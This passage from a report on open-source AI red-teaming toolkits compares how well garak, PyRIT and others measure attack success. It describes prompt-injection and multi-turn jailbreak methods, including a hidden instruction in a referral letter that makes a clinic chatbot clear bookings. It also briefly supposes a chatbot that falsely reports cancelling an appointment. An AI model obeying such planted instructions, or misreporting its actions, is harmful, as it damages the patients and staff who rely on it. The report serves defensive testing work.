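An evaluator, which garak calls a detector, then assesses each reply. The simplest detectors search for telltale phrases, such as an announcement that the jailbreak worked. Others are trained models that recognise toxic language or misleading claims. One detector checks whether the software packages a model recommends exist, because an attacker could register a made-up name and publish hostile code under it. All of these detectors can make mistakes, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that phrase-matching catches only failures that somebody has already seen.

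These detectors check only the chatbot's written replies. To catch a deleted booking, the tester would have to write a new detector that compares the clinic's calendar before and after the test.

At the end of a run, garak produces a full record of prompts, replies and verdicts, a separate list of successful attacks, and a summary that opens in a web browser. The tester should read some of the successful attacks before trusting the summary, because its scores are easy to misread.

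The attack success rate counts every reply, but an attacker may need only one success. garak therefore also estimates the chance that at least one of *k* tries at the same prompt succeeds. If a prompt received *n* replies and *c* of them were failures, the estimate is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* replies that contain no failure. With two failures in five replies, the estimate is 40% for one try, 70% for two and 90% for three. garak then averages the estimates across prompts.

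Two chatbots with the same attack success rate can have very different weaknesses. Suppose testers send 50 attack prompts five times each, and 50 of the 250 attempts succeed, a rate of 20%. If every prompt succeeded once, an attacker could expect about one success in five tries with almost any of them, and as garak's *Reporting* points out, a jailbreak with that success rate still works. If 10 prompts succeeded every time and the other 40 never did, the clinic would have 10 reliable attacks to study and defend against.

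garak also grades the target from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), in absolute terms and relative to a sample of other models. The relative grade depends on how many standard deviations the target is from the sample's average. If the other models resist an attack 95% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a target that resists 90% of the time scores −1. That is on the border of "much worse than average", although the target stopped nine attempts in ten. A target can also get a good relative grade just because the other models did badly. garak's *Calibration* explains that the sample favours open-weight models, which are easier to test, so a chatbot built on one of the strongest commercial models might get a flattering grade.

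garak's developers acknowledge these limits in its *FAQ*, which answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity and says that scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared. garak can also reduce a whole scan to one number, but garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on this number instead of the full report is a security risk. Managers who want a simple score for the board will probably be the most tempted to rely on it.

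### Conversations and repeatable tests

PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, is better suited to pursuing one goal through a long conversation. The tester writes the goal, such as getting the clinic's chatbot to reveal another patient's appointment, and gives it to a second model that plays the attacker. The attacking model sends a message, the chatbot replies, and an evaluator, which PyRIT calls a scorer, checks whether the attack has reached its goal. If it hasn't, the attacking model uses the reply to write its next message, and this repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on turns.

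Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes several strategies that PyRIT can use. One begins with harmless questions and asks for a little more each time. If the target refuses, PyRIT takes the attacking model back to an earlier point and tries a different approach. Another strategy explores several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. PyRIT can also send a fixed script, which doesn't need a second model.

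The attacking model works best without content moderation, because a moderated one may refuse to write attacks. This makes testing harder for a small organisation with access only to one provider's standard models. It could run an unmoderated open-weight model itself, but would need a powerful enough computer.

Testers also need to read the conversations. In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, the scorer gave a reply full marks for providing step-by-step lockpicking instructions, though it reads largely as an overview of tools and techniques. In another, the target model is also the scorer. This keeps the example short but would be a poor choice for a real test, because a model that doesn't detect a harmful request may not detect harm in its own answer either.

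*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* credits PyRIT with moving Microsoft's team from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. This is good evidence that experts find PyRIT useful, but weak evidence about novices, who would have to assemble an attack from its Python components.

Once testers have found a weakness, developers need to make sure it stays fixed. Microsoft released RAMPART for this purpose in May 2026. It is built on PyRIT and runs inside Pytest, a program for testing Python code automatically. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that developers connect their AI agent to RAMPART with an adapter and can then write tests for attacks and ordinary use.

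Suppose a tester discovers that a hidden line in a referral letter makes the chatbot clear Friday's bookings. A developer could write a test that gives that letter to a copy of the chatbot and checks that Friday's calendar doesn't change. A second test could use an ordinary letter and check that the chatbot still books the right appointment. The developer would run each test many times after every change, because an attack that works one time in 20 takes about 60 independent runs to catch with 95% probability.

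Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, told The Hacker News that PyRIT is designed mainly for security researchers examining a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers still building one. A clinic that buys its chatbot may not have the access RAMPART needs, but it could send the letter to its supplier and ask for a permanent test. Microsoft released another tool, Clarity, at the same time. It asks a team about its plans before anyone writes code, so it is closer to the early testing that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends.

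### Other tools and the installation problem

promptfoo is most useful for generating attacks that fit a particular application. For the clinic, these might involve appointments and referral letters instead of generic requests for forbidden content. The review site AppSecSanta recommends it to teams that want security tests as part of their wider software testing, and recommends garak to those that want a focused scan of a model.

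Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is best for building a custom test. According to CSET, it offers one interface for many kinds of AI system, but testers have to supply their own test data and write code for custom evaluations. UK AISI's documentation shows how to run an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and limit the number of messages or tokens it uses. When a conversation reaches the message limit, Inspect scores whatever the model has produced so far. A tester who sets the limit too low could miss an attack that needed only a few more messages.

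| Tool | Maintainer or owner | Main use | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning for many known weaknesses | A connection to the target and a choice of probes |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Pursuing a goal through a conversation | A goal, usually an attacking model, and Python code |
| RAMPART | Microsoft | Repeating tests while developers change an agent | An adapter and test cases |
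| promptfoo | OpenAI | Generating attacks for a particular application | Details of the application |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Building custom tests | Test data and code |
| BlackIce | Databricks | Installing many tools together | Docker and whatever each tool needs |

Installing several of these tools on one computer can be hard. Two tools may need different versions of the same software library, so installing the second can break the first. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes how a team at Databricks, a data and AI company, addressed this by putting 14 tools, including garak, PyRIT and promptfoo, into one Docker container. Users can start the container on their own computer or in the cloud.

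Each tool that runs from simple commands gets its own isolated libraries, while tools that users customise in Python share one set, in which Kaplan and colleagues have resolved the conflicts. The shared set also helps people who work in cloud notebooks, which typically allow only one Python set-up at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had to isolate three older tools that users would normally customise, because these clashed too badly with the newer ones.

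BlackIce also fixes the version of each tool, so two testers can run the same software. This can also save testers from having to rewrite their scripts when a tool changes. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* reports that PyRIT 1.0, released in July 2026, removed older programming interfaces, so existing scripts need changes. But a fixed version lacks any attacks added to the tool since, until somebody updates it and rebuilds the container.

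Kaplan and colleagues say BlackIce suits both novices and experts, but they don't report a trial with either group. BlackIce would probably save a student team hours of work, but the clinic's manager would still have to learn Docker, get access keys and decide which of the 14 tools to run.

### The attacker each tool assumes

CSET argues that every tool has a built-in threat model. The kinds of input it accepts, the data it uses and the way it automates attacks all reflect assumptions about who will attack and what harm they will do. CSET gives the example of a tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing confidential information. Its results would be a poor guide to whether the same assistant might destroy the company's systems on its own while working for an honest employee.

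A garak scan through the clinic's chat window simulates a hostile person typing messages. garak has probes for hidden instructions, but this set-up would deliver them as chat messages, not in attached letters. The scan also would not cover an honest patient who accidentally cancels the appointment of someone with the same name. The clinic could use RAMPART to test both cases, but someone would have to think of them first.

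Garak has adaptive probes and tests for many kinds of weakness, so CSET's description of it as a tool with a fixed set of attacks centred on prompt injection is too narrow, but the warning about mismatch still applies. When Derczynski and colleagues introduced garak, they said it didn't deal with problems in the wider system, such as weak access controls. The clinic's most important protection is probably limiting each chat to one patient's bookings, and a scan of the model's replies could easily fail to show that this limit is missing.

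garak's developers are trying to make scans depend more on the system's purpose. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a method that separates how an attack works from the behaviour it tries to produce. It also checks whether the model will do the same thing without any attack. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives standard doses to anyone who asks, for example, getting it to give one through an elaborate story isn't a successful jailbreak. The feature was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

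Even with the right attacker, a test can misjudge the target's replies. Of the 18 tools in CSET's survey that could run tests directly against a target, more than half used AI to score replies. CSET found no discussion of how reliable those scores were in the documentation of the tools it surveyed, and no tool with a built-in way for people to score replies. The clinic could export a sample of replies and ask a doctor to judge the medical advice, but an automated summary wouldn't prompt the manager to do so.

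### What "free" leaves out

A free licence doesn't cover model usage, programming or a safe place to run the test. Someone must also interpret the results and repair the system.

Model usage is the easiest of these costs to estimate. According to garak's documentation, a default run can involve 80,000 requests or more. If each prompt contains 200 tokens and each reply contains 150 (the reply limit in an example configuration from NVIDIA), scanning a model with no added instructions uses 16 million input tokens and 12 million output tokens. Scanning the clinic's chatbot would use far more input, because the model also processes the clinic's instructions with every message. If those instructions are 1,000 tokens long, the input rises to 96 million tokens.

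The table uses two assumed prices. The lower is $5 per million tokens, as in the earlier estimate for Microsoft's training labs. The higher is $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, from an example cost calculation by agentgateway, a project for managing traffic to AI models.

| Scan | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at lower price | Cost at higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
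| Bare model, 5 replies per prompt | 16 million | 12 million | $140 | $1,200 |
| Clinic's chatbot, 5 replies per prompt | 96 million | 12 million | $540 | $3,600 |
| Clinic's chatbot, 2 replies per prompt | 38.4 million | 4.8 million | $216 | $1,440 |

The estimate depends heavily on the length of the instructions, and it would be lower with a provider that discounts repeated text. It excludes charges for detectors that use a paid model. Its range is consistent with some users' experience. In *Feature Request*, Abhiraj-GetGarak wrote that scans of commercial models can cost hundreds of dollars and asked garak's developers to add a spending limit.

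Cheaper scans find fewer vulnerabilities. Garak's developers recommend at least two replies per prompt. If an attack works on 20% of tries, two replies have a 36% chance of revealing it, compared with 67% for five. Capping replies at 150 tokens also saves money, but it cuts off any harmful text that would have come later, so the detector can't flag it.

A PyRIT test can be cheaper because it pursues fewer goals. Suppose a tester tries 50 goals, with up to ten turns each and an average of 300 tokens per message. The attacking model and the target both reread the conversation at every turn, and the scorer reads each new reply. That comes to about 67,000 tokens per conversation, or $17 for all 50 at the lower price. Longer conversations quickly get more expensive because doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the text the models process. A good plan for a small budget would be to scan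 with a few relevant garak probes and spend the rest on long attacks against the most serious risks.

A tester who runs an open-weight model on an existing computer avoids the usage fee but may have to wait much longer. At 20 seconds per reply, 80,000 requests made one after another take more than 18 days. A hosted model that replies in three seconds would take nearly three days. garak can send 32 requests at once to a hosted model, which could cut the time to just over two hours if the service can handle that rate. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents garak to newcomers who want to test a model on hardware they already own. That is realistic for a few probes, but a full scan could occupy an ordinary office computer for weeks.

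The clinic also needs a copy of the chatbot for testing, with invented patients and a separate calendar, because sending thousands of attacks to the live one could cancel real appointments. The supplier may have to build that copy and give permission for the test. Building it could easily cost more than the model usage, especially if the booking system has no test version. Rubinlake also recommends keeping access keys and saved conversations in an isolated environment, because other people could learn how to attack the system from the records of a successful test.

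Staff time can cost more than the scan. If garak marked 2% of the 80,000 replies as failures, the tester would have 1,600 to review. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 13 hours and cost roughly $670 at $50 an hour, compared with $540 for the scan. The tester could sort the failures into groups and read a few from each, but might miss an unusual one. Somebody then has to change the chatbot, because the toolkits don't do this.

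All this limits who can use the tools by themselves. Derczynski and colleagues want to help "non-experts", but their examples are security professionals who don't know machine learning. These professionals are used to typing commands and reading logs. A web developer, an IT contractor or a supervised student team could also learn to run a scan, but most clinic managers would need help.

AI coding agents are making these toolkits easier to use for people who can't program. A current agent could probably install garak, write the configuration file and sort the failures. The user would still need to direct the agent and make sure it attacked a copy of the system, not the live one.

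### Dependence on corporate owners

Large companies maintain most of these tools, and OpenAI bought promptfoo in 2026. This helps small organisations because the companies pay developers to keep the tools working. CSET found that many tools had no active developer to add new attacks, so test results could look better each year simply because the attacks were getting old.

Corporate ownership also creates a conflict of interest. People can use promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, and NVIDIA makes open-weight models that garak can test. An owner decides which attacks to add first, and outsiders would struggle to notice if it gave low priority to a weakness in its own models. This doesn't show that either company has weakened a tool to favour its own products. A buyer making an important purchase could reduce the risk by running tools from two different owners.

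Toolkit owners can also change what they offer for free. *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports that promptfoo's free plan includes vulnerability scanning and 10,000 probes a month. Paid plans add shared dashboards and continuous monitoring. Sacra's *Promptfoo Probe-Based Pricing Model* explains that each request to the target counts as one probe, so the limit isn't comparable to garak's 190 packaged attacks.

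The clinic could run 400 attacks five times each, and run this test five times a month, without exceeding that limit. But a charity network that ran the same test on 20 chatbots every week would need about 160,000 requests in four weeks, 16 times the free allowance. Organisations that test on behalf of many small ones are the most likely to exceed it.

An open licence offers some protection if a toolkit's owner stops developing it. Derczynski and colleagues released garak under the Apache 2.0 licence, and PyRIT uses the MIT licence, so other people could copy the code of either tool and continue developing it. That would take skilled maintainers, whom a group of small charities probably couldn't afford. The charities can still protect their own work by keeping their test letters, goals and expected results in ordinary files that another tool could use.

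### Attackers can use them too

Criminals can download the same tools, as they already have in ordinary cybersecurity. *From Defense to Offense*, research by Hilt and Zahravi for the security company Trend Micro, describes how the state-linked hacking group APT41 used a red-team tool called GC2 to send instructions to infected computers through Google Sheets and Google Drive. According to Hilt and Zahravi, attackers sometimes use such software unchanged, but they may also disguise it or build their own tools from its code. They gain much the same benefits that defenders want, which are less work and a higher success rate.

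This example shows that releasing a security tool can help attackers, but it doesn't show how much an AI toolkit would help them. GC2 controls computers that someone has already broken into, while garak sends prompts and scores the replies. Many of garak's attacks come from published research, so an attacker could find them elsewhere. A full garak scan sends so many requests that the owner of a monitored chatbot should notice it. PyRIT may be more useful to an attacker because it can plan a conversation and adapt when the target refuses, which reduces the skilled work an attacker has to do.

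Derczynski and colleagues accept that releasing garak might initially help malicious users, but argue that safety usually improves overall when people report the weaknesses they find. They also argue that published attacks on ordinary software have encouraged research into defences. Sinha and colleagues make a similar argument about finding and patching flaws before a system goes live. Microsoft's red team recognises that a powerful tool can do more good or more damage, and says it released PyRIT openly to help other organisations find weaknesses in their own systems.

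Defenders have some advantages over outside attackers. The clinic can test a private copy before patients use it, read every log and change the booking system. An outsider may be able to send only a limited number of messages and can't always tell whether an attack worked. But these advantages help only if the clinic runs the test and fixes what it finds, and many weaknesses in models have no complete patch.

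The evidence on AI toolkits is thin on both sides. Hilt and Zahravi document the misuse of ordinary red-team software, and Derczynski and colleagues base their reply on research into ordinary security. Neither source measures how often attackers use AI toolkits or how many attacks defenders prevent with them. Open release still seems reasonable for attacks that are already public, since withholding a convenient copy would hinder small defenders more than determined criminals. The case for release is weaker for a new attack that works on many systems and that suppliers haven't had time to address.

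Even if defenders gain more overall, the gains may be unequal. Suppose garak's developers add a new attack. A large bank fixes its chatbot after 7 days, criminals start using the attack after 10, and the clinic's supplier fixes its chatbot after 60. The bank is never exposed, but the clinic is exposed for 50 days. The developers could narrow this gap by warning suppliers before publishing an attack and by including a suggested defence. To get direct evidence on whether defenders benefit more, researchers could record when suppliers fix their systems and when the attack first appears in real use.

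## Laboratory tests of toolkit accuracy

A toolkit's report usually starts with an attack success rate. If the rate for the clinic's chatbot were 12%, the manager might delay the launch, change supplier or accept the risk. A non-expert can rely on that number only if the toolkit's evaluator is usually right about which attacks worked. Researchers have tested this by having different evaluators and people judge the same replies, then comparing their verdicts. The results are poor enough that a rate is not a sound basis for a decision unless someone has read some of the replies used to calculate it.

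### How the evaluator affects the rate

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the attack success rate (ASR) as:

ASR(*E*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *E*(*xᵢ*, *M*(*xᵢ*))

*N* is the number of attempts, *xᵢ* is one attack and *M*(*xᵢ*) is the model's reply to it. *E* is 1 if the evaluator counts the reply as a success and 0 otherwise. A different evaluator can therefore produce a different rate from the same replies.

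The disagreement rate, *D*, is the share of replies that two evaluators judge differently:

*D* = (number of replies where *E*₁ ≠ *E*₂) / *N*

Suppose evaluators A and B judge the same 100 replies. A marks 40 as successes, and B marks 15, including 10 that A also marked.

| | B: success | B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: success | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| A: failure | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

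A reports a rate of 40% and B reports 15%. They disagree on 35 replies, so *D* is 0.35. They agree on the other 65%, but chance alone would produce 57% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.19. A and B can also disagree when their rates are similar. If each marked 20 successes but never the same ones, both would report 20% and they would disagree on 40 replies.

Finding out which evaluator is right requires a trusted set of labels, usually from people. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how an evaluator's mistakes affect the rate it reports on average:

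Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the evaluator catches, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This would happen if it caught 76% of real successes and wrongly counted 16% of failures on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. A buyer would prefer the system with the lower score, though both are equally weak.

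False alarms matter most when a chatbot is well defended. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the evaluator detects 90% of those but also counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. It will report a success rate of about 5.9%, and about 85% of the successes it reports will be false alarms.

Success rates can also differ because the tests differ. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%, because the new method had 392 tries at each goal and the older one had a single try. An attack with a 1% chance of working would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The choice of goals also affects the rate. In another study's set of ten supposedly forbidden political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies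 for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that a banking chatbot's rate can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking.

### Four scanners in 2024

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval, a Meta tool that focuses on insecure code. The Fujitsu researchers sent about 5,000 prompts to four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. Garak reported a 55% success rate for jailbreaks of GPT-4o, compared with 49% for CyberSecEval, 9% for PyRIT and 8% for Giskard. Each tool used its own attacks and evaluators, so these figures can't show how vulnerable GPT-4o was.

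At worst, garak had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Many of its evaluators relied on fixed rules, and one missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked a colon that the rule expected. A rule in Giskard treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even when the word appeared in an offer to produce unethical content. Evaluators that used a language model were more reliable overall but also made mistakes. In one case, a reply began with a refusal but went on to explain how to hide digital tracks. The evaluator identified the advice as harmful but still marked the reply safe because part of it was a refusal.

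Brokman and colleagues tested a 0.2 development version of PyRIT and a 0.9-series version of garak. The tools have changed a lot since then, so the reported rates are now only of historical interest. But the weakness the researchers found in garak's evaluators remained in version 0.13.2, where 82% of the built-in evaluators used fixed rules or similar shortcuts.

Brokman and colleagues also proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for evaluators. A tool that fell below the minimum for one kind of weakness could not claim to test for it. This would help small buyers, who can't easily check a tool's accuracy themselves.

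### Testing garak's evaluators in 2026

Erez and colleagues, also at Fujitsu, ran garak 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, using up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

garak's own evaluators judged the replies, and then Grok-4.1 judged the same replies using a general description of a successful attack. In 22 of the 25 categories, the two disagreed on more than 5% of replies, the threshold the researchers had set for concern. In six categories they disagreed on more than half.

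Disagreement between evaluators doesn't show which is right, so Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge each reply in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. It worked through several checks before answering yes or no, and the researchers used its answers as the key. Replacing garak's evaluators with Grok-4.1 raised agreement with this key from 72% of replies to 89%.

| Attack category | garak's evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
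|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Requests for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Recovering training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| **All 22 unstable categories** | **72.4%** | **89.3%** |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that garak's evaluator and GPT-5.2 used opposite definitions of success for misleading claims. Reversing every verdict would have produced an accuracy of 98%, higher than Grok-4.1's. Some of the overall gain may therefore come from correcting a few mismatched definitions. For hidden instructions, the attack that threatens the clinic's referral letters, garak's evaluator was already almost as accurate as Grok-4.1, and in four categories it was more accurate.

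GPT-5.2 produced the answer key, so the paper's first author checked it by labelling 200 replies by hand. GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of these labels (kappa 0.85), counting ten failed attacks as successes and missing four real ones. If it was right 93% of the time throughout the study, Grok-4.1's true accuracy was between 82% and 96%, and that of garak's evaluators was between 65% and 79%, so Grok-4.1 would still be ahead. But the sample had only about eight replies per category, all labelled by one person, which is weak evidence that the key is accurate in any particular category.

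Erez and colleagues also give each rate from Grok-4.1 a margin of uncertainty, equal to the share of replies on which it disagreed with GPT-5.2. The reported margins reach 33 percentage points either way, so if Grok-4.1 gives a rate of 40%, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 73%. This is a worst case because it assumes that every mistake pushes the rate in the same direction, while in practice false alarms and missed attacks partly cancel out. However, Grok-4.1's accuracy of 59.5% on controversial topics implies a wider margin of about 40 points.

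Better evaluation was cheap. Using Grok-4.1 to evaluate every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14 to $15. The scan cost much less than the earlier estimates for the clinic because it was far smaller than garak's default. Replacing only the few evaluators where the switch helped most raised accuracy to 81.9% for 15 cents, and replacing a larger group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements, then dipped as Grok-4.1 replaced garak evaluators that were more accurate in their categories.

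Hidden-instruction attacks made up nearly half of the text Grok-4.1 processed, but the gain on them was only two points. A small team could keep garak's evaluator for these attacks and pay for replacements for the others. The $5.25 figure excludes the check by GPT-5.2 and the time needed to connect the new evaluators.

### Mistakes by AI evaluators

Using an AI model as the evaluator doesn't ensure accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that four open-weight models gave under attack. An automatic evaluator had marked all of them as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. The paper also tested four other AI evaluators on 2,746 of the replies, half harmful and half harmless. On average, they did only slightly better than chance.

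This is compatible with the 89% that Erez and colleagues found. The coin-toss sample left out every reply that the initial evaluator had marked safe, including most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The four evaluators were also specialised safety models and older than Grok-4.1. The result is still a serious warning for a clinic manager, because a toolkit's list of successful attacks contains only replies that an evaluator has flagged.

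The more tries an attack makes, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If an evaluator wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, 100 tries against a chatbot that never complies have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it ranked best before the researchers corrected for false alarms and worst afterward.

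*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at one, and multiplying the reported rate by the evaluator's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. The multiplication corrects for false alarms but not for missed attacks. Using several evaluators is not a reliable substitute for human labels, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Erez and colleagues got a similar result when they combined Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 by majority vote. The vote matched their key 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone.

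Some disagreements between evaluators reflect different ideas of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, of which only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. It also compares eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. One researcher's hand labels gave attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

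Two of the evaluators disagreed about whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was weaker. OpenAI's moderation tool judged each reply without the request and made Llama 3 look worse by flagging many of its refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. Another evaluator missed 14 successful requests to Llama 3 for misinformation, such as fake news, so Llama 2 looked worse. Results also changed with the cut-off for success. One evaluator scored harm from 1 to 5, and the success rate it measured fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when Wan and colleagues counted only scores of 5 instead of 3 and above.

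A language model that received written criteria and answered yes or no agreed more closely with the hand labels than any other evaluator (kappa 0.81). The clinic could copy this approach by asking a model whether a reply reveals the time of another patient's appointment, which is much easier to judge consistently than whether the reply is harmful.

### Replies and actions

An evaluator can judge all of an AI agent's replies correctly and still miss what the agent did. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) estimates that PyRIT covers more than 95% of the core work of sending attacks, scoring replies and keeping records, and 80% of the work of testing how agents respond in text to attempts to change their role, memory or goals. It estimates 40% coverage for checking what an agent does. These figures don't measure how often PyRIT's verdicts are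 correct.

Like garak's detectors, PyRIT scores only what the clinic's chatbot writes, so it would miss a successful attack if the chatbot refused to cancel an appointment and then cancelled it anyway. It could also record a success if the chatbot falsely said it had cancelled the appointment. Checking the calendar would catch both mistakes.

The Cloud Security Alliance also says that PyRIT relies on an expert to choose the strategy, select suitable attacking and evaluator models, and interpret the findings. Beginners face a steep learning curve, with little built-in reporting to help them. The evaluation came out shortly before PyRIT 1.0, so some details may have changed.

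Scanners that inspect add-ons for agents, such as the one the University of Washington students used, also have accuracy problems. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied three scanners on ClawHub, a public library of add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 add-ons that all three had checked. Two reviewers then judged 180 add-ons without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanner based on a language model flagged 61% of the add-ons that the reviewers thought needed human attention, while the other two flagged 22% and 25%.

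About 24% of the add-ons that none of the three scanners flagged still needed attention, though they were not necessarily malicious, so a clean result from all three was weak reassurance. The 180 add-ons came from a pool of just 276, so the percentages may not hold for the whole library. Other studies also found little overlap between scanners. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), 82% of the flagged add-ons were flagged by only one of three scanners, and *Context Matters* (2026) found that scanners rarely agreed.

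### Pooling repeated runs

A success rate measured from few attempts is imprecise, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) used its own open-source toolkit to try 25 jailbreak conversations on each of nine open-weight models. According to the toolkit's AI evaluator, 17 of the 25 succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, a rate of 68% with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 83%.

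Because a model's replies vary, Lempinen and colleagues argue that testers should repeat a test under the same conditions and pool the results. In their toolkit, they suggest at least 100 runs. With 68 successes in 100 independent attempts, the interval would narrow to about 58% to 76%. Running the same 25 conversations four times would be less informative, because it would average out random variation in the model's replies in those scenarios but tell the tester nothing about others.

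Pooling can't correct a biased evaluator either. Lempinen and colleagues ran their test both with an attacking model that adapted its messages to the replies and with a fixed script. They then checked all 450 verdicts by hand.

| Attack | Successes according to the evaluator | Successes according to people | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 113 of 225 (50%) | 108 of 225 (48%) | 92% |
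| Fixed script | 60 of 225 (27%) | 19 of 225 (8%) | 79% |

With the fixed script, conversations often drifted away from the intended attack, and the evaluator counted many of the resulting replies as successes. A hand count confirmed only 16 of the 60 it flagged. The adaptive attack was almost six times as effective as the script by the hand count, but only about twice as effective by the evaluator's count. Running the script more times would have made the evaluator's estimate more precise without correcting this error.

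For one model, Qwen 3.5, the evaluator and the hand labels ranked the two attacks in opposite order. The evaluator gave a success rate of 20% for the script and 8% for the adaptive attack, whereas the hand labels gave 4% and 12%. The hand-labeled difference is only one success against three, which could be chance, but a tester who trusted the evaluator would have dismissed the adaptive attack as weaker.

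### Checks for a small team

These errors harm organisations without experts most. A bank's security team might notice an implausible rate, open the log of replies and replace the evaluator, while a clinic manager may see only the summary. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) points out that garak's web report doesn't let users inspect individual failures. A manager who never opens the full log could pay a developer to fix false alarms, launch a chatbot with real flaws, or choose the weaker of two suppliers.

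Small organisations do have one advantage in judging replies, which is their knowledge of the subject. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Likewise, the clinic's doctor can judge advice about a dose better than most security testers can.

The most useful check is to label a sample by hand. Suppose a scan produces 1,000 replies and the evaluator flags 80. The manager and the doctor read all 80, along with 100 chosen at random from the other 920. The flagged and unflagged replies should be mixed together, with the evaluator's verdicts hidden so that they don't influence the readers.

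| Replies | Total | Read | Real successes found | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 920 | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **180** | **33** | **41** |

The best estimate is about 4%, half the reported rate. One success in a sample of 100 is consistent with about 2 to 50 successes among all 920 unflagged replies, so the true rate for this scan probably lies between 3% and 8%. At 30 seconds a reply, labelling takes each of the two readers an hour and a half and costs $150 in total at $50 an hour. If that is too much, one person can label the replies and ask the other about the doubtful ones.

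An evaluator that flags too much suits this method better than one that flags too little, because people can discard false alarms more easily than they can find missed attacks. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, a free safety classifier, flagged 65 of the 1,040 replies, including 45 of the 48 successful attacks. A reviewer would have needed to read only those 65 to discard the 20 false alarms.

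The clinic should also repeat the scan, at least for the attacks that could do the most harm. Three runs won't measure a rare failure precisely, but they will show whether the results vary widely. The manager should report the combined counts alongside the result of each run, since reporting only the best or worst run would mislead the board.

The final report should give a range instead of a single rate, along with the number of attempts, the toolkit version, the evaluator and the definition of success. If two evaluators give different rates, the report should include both. But the clinic doesn't need a precise rate before it acts. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can be used just to prove that a weakness exists. One confirmed reply that reveals another patient's appointment is enough reason to fix the chatbot, whether the true rate is 3% or 8%.

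## Shared knowledge bases and what they cover

Before a tester runs a scan, someone has to decide which attacks to try. Records of earlier attacks can help, especially if that person has never seen an AI system fail. Four of the main records are free to read. MITRE ATLAS describes attackers' methods, OWASP ranks the most serious risks, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) collects cases of harm.

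### Four kinds of record

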